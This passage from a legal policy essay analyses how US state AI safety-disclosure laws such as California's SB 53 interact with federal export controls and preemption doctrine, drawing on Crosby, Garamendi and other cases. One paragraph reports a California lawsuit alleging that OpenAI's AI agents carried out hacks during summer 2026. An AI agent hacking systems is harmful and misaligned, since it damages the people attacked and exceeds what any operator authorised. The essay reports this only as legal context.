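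The companies withheld the methods because an attacker could use them. Export law had little to do with the decision. It might restrict emailing the methods to a foreign colleague, but it would not normally stop the companies from publishing a written explanation, and their statement does not mention export controls. A redaction clause limited to export-controlled material would not have been enough here, which is a good argument for the broader grounds in SB 53.

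### Does disclosure guide attackers?

Even a careful report can reveal sensitive information. A description of how a company protects its weights might help a thief. Reporting that a cryptographic weakness exists and that post-quantum systems do not share it gives cryptographers a better idea of where to look. California's legislators accepted part of this argument in SB 53, finding that incident reports and assessments of internal use may contain information that could threaten public safety if made public.

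A common reply is that developers were publishing this kind of material before any law required it. In SB 53, the legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already an "industry best practice" among major developers, and said it aimed to make reporting consistent across companies. Anthropic also volunteered a pilot report in October 2025, and is unlikely to have done so if it thought the report would help people misuse its models.

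This is convincing for frameworks, thresholds and test scores. It is less so for a newly discovered ability, because developers chose what went into their voluntary reports and were writing about weaker models. A level of detail that was harmless in 2025 might be harmful for a model that can find flaws in the internet's cryptography.

But the redaction clause leaves developers with most of that choice, because they can still withhold the dangerous details. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer release a frontier model without an account of its catastrophic risks, or cut a passage from that account without comment.

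Secrecy also harms defenders. A bank that doesn't know about a weakness in its encryption has no reason to replace that encryption quickly. After Anthropic and OpenAI found such weaknesses, they moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they publicly supported the government's call for everyone else to speed up. Other organisations could act on that warning without knowing how the attacks work.

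### Can "national security" hide too much?

The opposite worry is that a developer will use the clause to hide bad news. Evidence that a model can help make a weapon is both embarrassing for the company and sensitive for national security, and the stronger the evidence, the easier it is to justify hiding. SB 53 does not require developers to weigh the public's interest in knowing, and it does not exempt conclusions from redaction, so a company could try to redact the fact that its model had crossed a danger threshold.

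A developer would probably struggle to show that it needed to redact the fact that its model crossed a threshold. Readers cannot misuse that fact, and OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that a developer can publish it. METR's November assessment sensibly made its main conclusions public and withheld much of the evidence. Courts often defer to the government on national security, but they have less reason to defer to a company that invokes it on its own behalf.

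So far, trade-secret claims seem more likely than national-security claims to lead to over-redaction. A press release promoting SB 53 on the California State Senate website said that companies would disclose their protocols and risk evaluations in redacted form "to protect intellectual property". Anthropic gave METR a commercial reason for its largest known redactions. Tightening only the national-security ground would not have affected those redactions.

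METR's terms with Anthropic for the November work suggest a better check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify a redaction, but not to say whether the passage would change a reader's mind. An outsider who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions can judge that more credibly than the company can. From 2028 the Illinois auditor will have read both, but SB 315 requires the auditor to determine only whether the developer complied with the law.

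## Which law prevails if a state duty and an export rule collide?

Federal law prevails. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute or regulation displaces any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. A developer therefore can't excuse an illegal export by saying that California required it. But a court displaces only the part of a state law that conflicts, and SB 53 gives developers so much discretion that a conflict would be rare.

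The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that preemption can be express or implied. It is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when the structure and purpose of a federal law show that Congress meant to displace state law without saying so. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, reprint the Supreme Court's account of implied preemption in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). A state law gives way if:

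- Congress intended federal law to "occupy the field";
- a company cannot obey both laws; or
- the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

### Does the export statute expressly displace state law?

ECRA, the statute behind the EAR, expressly preempts some state laws on foreign boycotts. Some governments refuse to trade with companies that deal with a country they oppose, and ask exporters about their business ties. ECRA requires the President to stop Americans from cooperating with such boycotts when they target friendly countries. A clause in Title 50 of the U.S. Code preempts state laws about participating in these boycotts or about "the furnishing of information regarding" them. The clause would cover a state law that required exporters to answer a boycott questionnaire, but not a law about AI safety reports. ECRA's export control provisions do not appear to include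 a similar clause.

This helps the states, because it shows that Congress knew how to displace state rules about information and did so on one subject. But the inference is not very strong. The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained nearly the same clause (U.S. Code, 2000), so Congress may simply have carried it over in 2018 without considering other state laws. In *Crosby*, the Supreme Court also declined to read much into Congress's silence, because legislators may expect courts to find implied preemption where needed.

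A court would probably not find that export law occupies the whole field of AI disclosure. California could hardly set up its own licensing system for chips going to China, but SB 53 regulates what companies tell the public and state officials about dangerous products. The EAR also exclude published information, so it would be odd to read them as the only law on what companies publish.

### Can it be impossible to obey both laws?

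A developer can almost always obey both the state duty and the export rule. Publishing does not normally break the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the developer can redact anything another federal rule forbids it to publish. In a confidential filing, it can leave out the restricted passage.

The Supreme Court called impossibility a "demanding defense" in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about drug labels. To meet that standard, a developer would have to show that an export rule applies to a passage, not merely worry that one might. A classification from BIS would be good evidence.

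A state investigation could produce a harder case. Suppose BIS has sent a developer an is-informed letter covering a model's unpublished test results. California's attorney general then subpoenas the results and gives them to a specialist who is a foreign national. The developer could apply for a licence, so California might argue that the developer can obey both laws.

That argument would probably fail. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced state claims against generic drug makers because they could not strengthen their warning labels without federal help. The Court reasoned that a company cannot comply with state law on its own if it needs a federal agency's special permission to do so. The developer would therefore not have to wait for BIS to refuse a licence. California could not easily reply that the developer should have kept the model off the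 market, because the Court rejected a similar argument about a drug in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013).

But the developer could still give the results to an investigator who is a US citizen or permanent resident, because that is not an export. Complying with both laws would be impossible only if the state required disclosure to a foreign reader, which SB 53 does not do.

### Where SB 53 yields to federal law

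The California Legislature wrote several clauses into SB 53 that reduce the chance of a collision. Under one, the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Constitution would produce that result anyway, but the words "to the extent" limit the exception to the preempted parts of the act, and another clause keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down part of it. If a federal rule barred developers from publishing results on biological weapons, they would still have to publish their results on cyberattacks.

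A second clause goes further than the Constitution requires. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Suppose a developer tests a model with a federal laboratory under a contract that forbids it to disclose the results. SB 53 would normally require a summary of those results, but it does not in this case. If the contract only required the developer to consult the laboratory before publishing, there would be no strict conflict, since the developer could comply with both.

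The contract clause could give federal agencies an easier way to keep a result secret than export law does. They would need only the developer's agreement, not a control-list entry or a finding about military intelligence. A developer with an embarrassing result might be glad to agree. The developer might not have to explain the gap in its report, because the duty to explain applies to redactions and the act would not require the missing material.

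SB 53 also lets California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, even if it doesn't require any report to the state. Once a developer tells the office that it will follow the designated federal standard, complying with that standard counts as complying with California's, and breaking it violates SB 53.

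Substituting a federal standard for California's incident-reporting rules would reduce the export problem, because the technical details of an incident would go to federal officials. It would not remove the problem entirely, because the substitution does not cover the duties to publish and to send quarterly summaries about internal use, which are in the preceding section. California does not appear to have designated any federal standard so far.

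The Supremacy Clause also applies to New York's and Illinois's laws, whatever their wording. By contrast, a state chooses whether to defer to federal contracts or accept federal reports.

### The Massachusetts Burma law

Federal law can override a state law even if companies can obey both. In 1996, Massachusetts restricted state agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions. A company could have obeyed both laws by staying out of Burma, but in *Crosby* the Supreme Court unanimously held that the state law was an obstacle to the federal one.

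Justice David Souter gave three reasons. Congress had given the President discretion over the sanctions, including the power to suspend them for national security. Congress had also limited the sanctions to US persons and new investment, while Massachusetts penalised companies for conduct Congress had chosen to allow. Finally, Congress had told the President to work with other countries on a common strategy. If Massachusetts kept up its own pressure whatever he decided, he would have less to offer Burma in negotiations.

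A developer could compare this with BIS's power to decide who receives sensitive technology. But *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* (Spiro, 2000) describes the ruling as narrow, and the Court relied on a federal statute aimed at the same country as the state law. ECRA, by contrast, sets no policy on how much AI companies should tell the public.

### The Holocaust insurance law

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the present question because it concerned a California disclosure law. Many Jewish families in Europe had bought life insurance before the Second World War. The Nazis confiscated many of the policies, and after the war insurers often refused to pay, sometimes because heirs had no documents. In 1999, California ordered every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the details of all policies that it or a related company had sold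 in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The state would put the information in a public registry. An insurer that failed to comply would lose its California licence.

In 2000, President Clinton signed an agreement under which Germany would set up a fund of 10 billion marks, half from the government and half from companies. The two countries agreed that insurance claims would go through a voluntary international commission. German companies wanted "legal peace" in return. Stuart Eizenstat, the American official leading the effort, had already warned California in writing that its law was damaging the commission and might derail the agreement. The state's insurance commissioner said he would enforce it anyway.

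The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Souter accepted that the agreements did not expressly preempt state laws. Federal policy still prevailed because California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". Both governments wanted survivors to receive compensation, but that shared aim did not resolve the conflict between their methods. The Court refused to consider whether California's approach would have worked better.

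Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices John Paul Stevens, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. According to FindLaw's commentary, she would have required an actual conflict between the state law and the terms of an agreement. She found the claim of conflict especially weak because California was only asking for information. Because she was in the minority, California can't defend SB 53 just by arguing that a disclosure law doesn't interfere with federal policy.

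Among the decision's many critics, Denning and Ramsey (2004) argue in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi and Executive Preemption in Foreign Affairs* that the Court invented a presidential power to override state laws. Previously, a president who wanted to override a state law usually had to persuade Congress to pass a statute or the Senate to approve a treaty. Under *Garamendi*, they write, Congress needs a veto-proof majority to stop him. Ramsey was not neutral, since he had advised California's insurance department in the case, but the Congressional Research Service (2007) also found the ruling's scope unclear.

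The Supreme Court later read *Garamendi* narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international court's judgment. The Court described *Garamendi* and similar cases as involving agreements to settle claims against foreign governments or nationals. A presidential preference for less regulation of American AI companies is very different from such an agreement.

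### How SB 53 compares

| | Holocaust insurance law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies disclose | Details of every policy sold in Europe from 1920 to 1945 | Safety policies and summaries of risk assessments; brief incident reports |
| Who can read it | Public | Public for frameworks and transparency reports; officials for the rest |
| Protection for sensitive material | The Court called the disclosure duty "indiscriminate" | Redactions in public documents; limited access to internal-use summaries |
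| Penalty | Suspension of the insurer's licence | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal policy at stake | Voluntary settlement, backed by agreements with foreign governments | Licensing exports of controlled items |

The two laws differ most in how they relate to federal policy. Publishing every European insurance policy would have undercut the commission's rules on disclosure and conflicted with German privacy law. Publishing a safety report does not undercut the EAR in the same way, because the EAR allow people to publish unclassified technology.

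California also has a stronger interest in SB 53 than it had in the insurance law. The Court said that any doubt about the conflict would count against the insurance law, because the state had a weak claim to regulate old policies that European companies had sold to Europeans. It contrasted that law with "blue sky" laws, which are general state rules on selling securities. SB 53 looks more like a blue sky law because it applies to American and foreign developers alike and concerns models that could hurt Californians now.

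The insurance case does resemble this one in some ways. AI developers operate worldwide, as the insurers did, and the Trump administration has sought voluntary commitments from them while California imposes legal duties. In September 2026, several companies signed one set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. A government lawyer could argue that the President has again chosen a gentler approach than the state's. But the accord is with companies, not foreign governments, and a voluntary promise to the President is not a federal law that displaces state law.

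### The best case for federal displacement

The federal government would do better to challenge one application of a state law than all of SB 53. Suppose BIS finds that foreign military intelligence could use a model's unpublished cyber results and requires a licence to export them. A state then orders the developer to publish the results in full.

The government could argue that the EAR's exclusion for published information rests on the assumption that the owner of a technology decides whether to publish it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so the exclusion may remove little technology from BIS's control in practice. If a state could order companies to publish, it could remove technology from federal control at will. BIS would lose the kind of flexible authority that the Court protected in *Crosby*, and it could not regain control of the information once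 it was online.

This argument would be strong against a law that required developers to publish complete laboratory protocols or methods of attack, but it is weak against SB 53, which requires a summary and lets developers redact for national security. It might have some force against New York if the state's office sent controlled technology to a foreign regulator, because the state itself would then be exporting the technology. A court could forbid that transfer and leave the rest of the RAISE Act in place.

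The government would also have to defend BIS's power to issue its letter, because a federal agency's order displaces state law only if the agency had the power to issue it. A state attorney general would therefore raise again the doubts about whether Lutnick could rely on ECRA and section 744.22(b) for his June 2026 letter.

### The best case for coexistence

The states have the better argument under the current laws. Federal policy leaves even full publication largely unrestricted, so a court would have trouble finding that state-mandated summaries defeat that policy.

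Breedon (2007) criticises a lower court for stretching *Garamendi*, arguing that the Supreme Court's decision in that case assumed a formal source of federal law, a connection with foreign affairs and an executive intention to displace state law. The EAR clearly meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to establish, since nothing in BIS's rules on published information suggests that the agency meant to override state disclosure laws.

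However, coexistence depends partly on how the states enforce their laws. If BIS told a developer to withhold a passage and California then fined the developer for redacting it, the redaction clause would have failed to prevent a conflict. The developer could argue that federal law preempts the fine, and would probably win if BIS's instruction was lawful. It could also make the simpler argument that SB 53 itself allows the redaction, since the developer made it to comply with federal law.

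### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

The federal government has been trying to displace state AI laws for a year, mostly for reasons unrelated to exports. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The order relied on the cost of differing state rules, the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce, and free speech, not on export control.

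An executive order can direct agencies, but neither an order nor a Commerce Department list of objectionable state laws repeals a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's position, as the headline states it, is right about a president acting alone but too broad about agencies, which can displace state law by regulation if Congress has given them the power. The Federal Communications Commission would therefore have to show that its authority over communications extends to safety reports about AI models, which seems doubtful.

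The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53. California is the plaintiff in the most prominent recent case about withheld information. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over hacks that the company's AI agents carried out that summer. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

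Johnson's account mentions neither SB 53 nor export controls, so this is not yet an example of a state duty conflicting with an export rule. It could become one if OpenAI cited export rules in refusing to hand over raw records of the hacks. A judge might then have to decide whether the records contained controlled technology and who in the attorney general's office could read them.

Congress could displace the state laws directly. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would instead have to address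 and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft, called the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year. It also reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

The draft's wording might not displace all of SB 53. A framework describes how a company develops its models, so the duty to publish one probably "targets" development. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so California could argue that this duty targets deployment.

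*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a different draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. As reported, both drafts regulate AI safety directly and do not use export control to justify overriding state law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the results could bring a federal standard.

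A federal disclosure standard would not necessarily settle the export question. If Congress required developers to disclose catastrophic risks, a passage about a listed virus could raise the same doubts about export controls in a federal report as in a California one. Preemption could not resolve those doubts, because both duties would be federal. A court would try to give effect to both duties, and would let the new statute override the EAR only if it could not reconcile the two.
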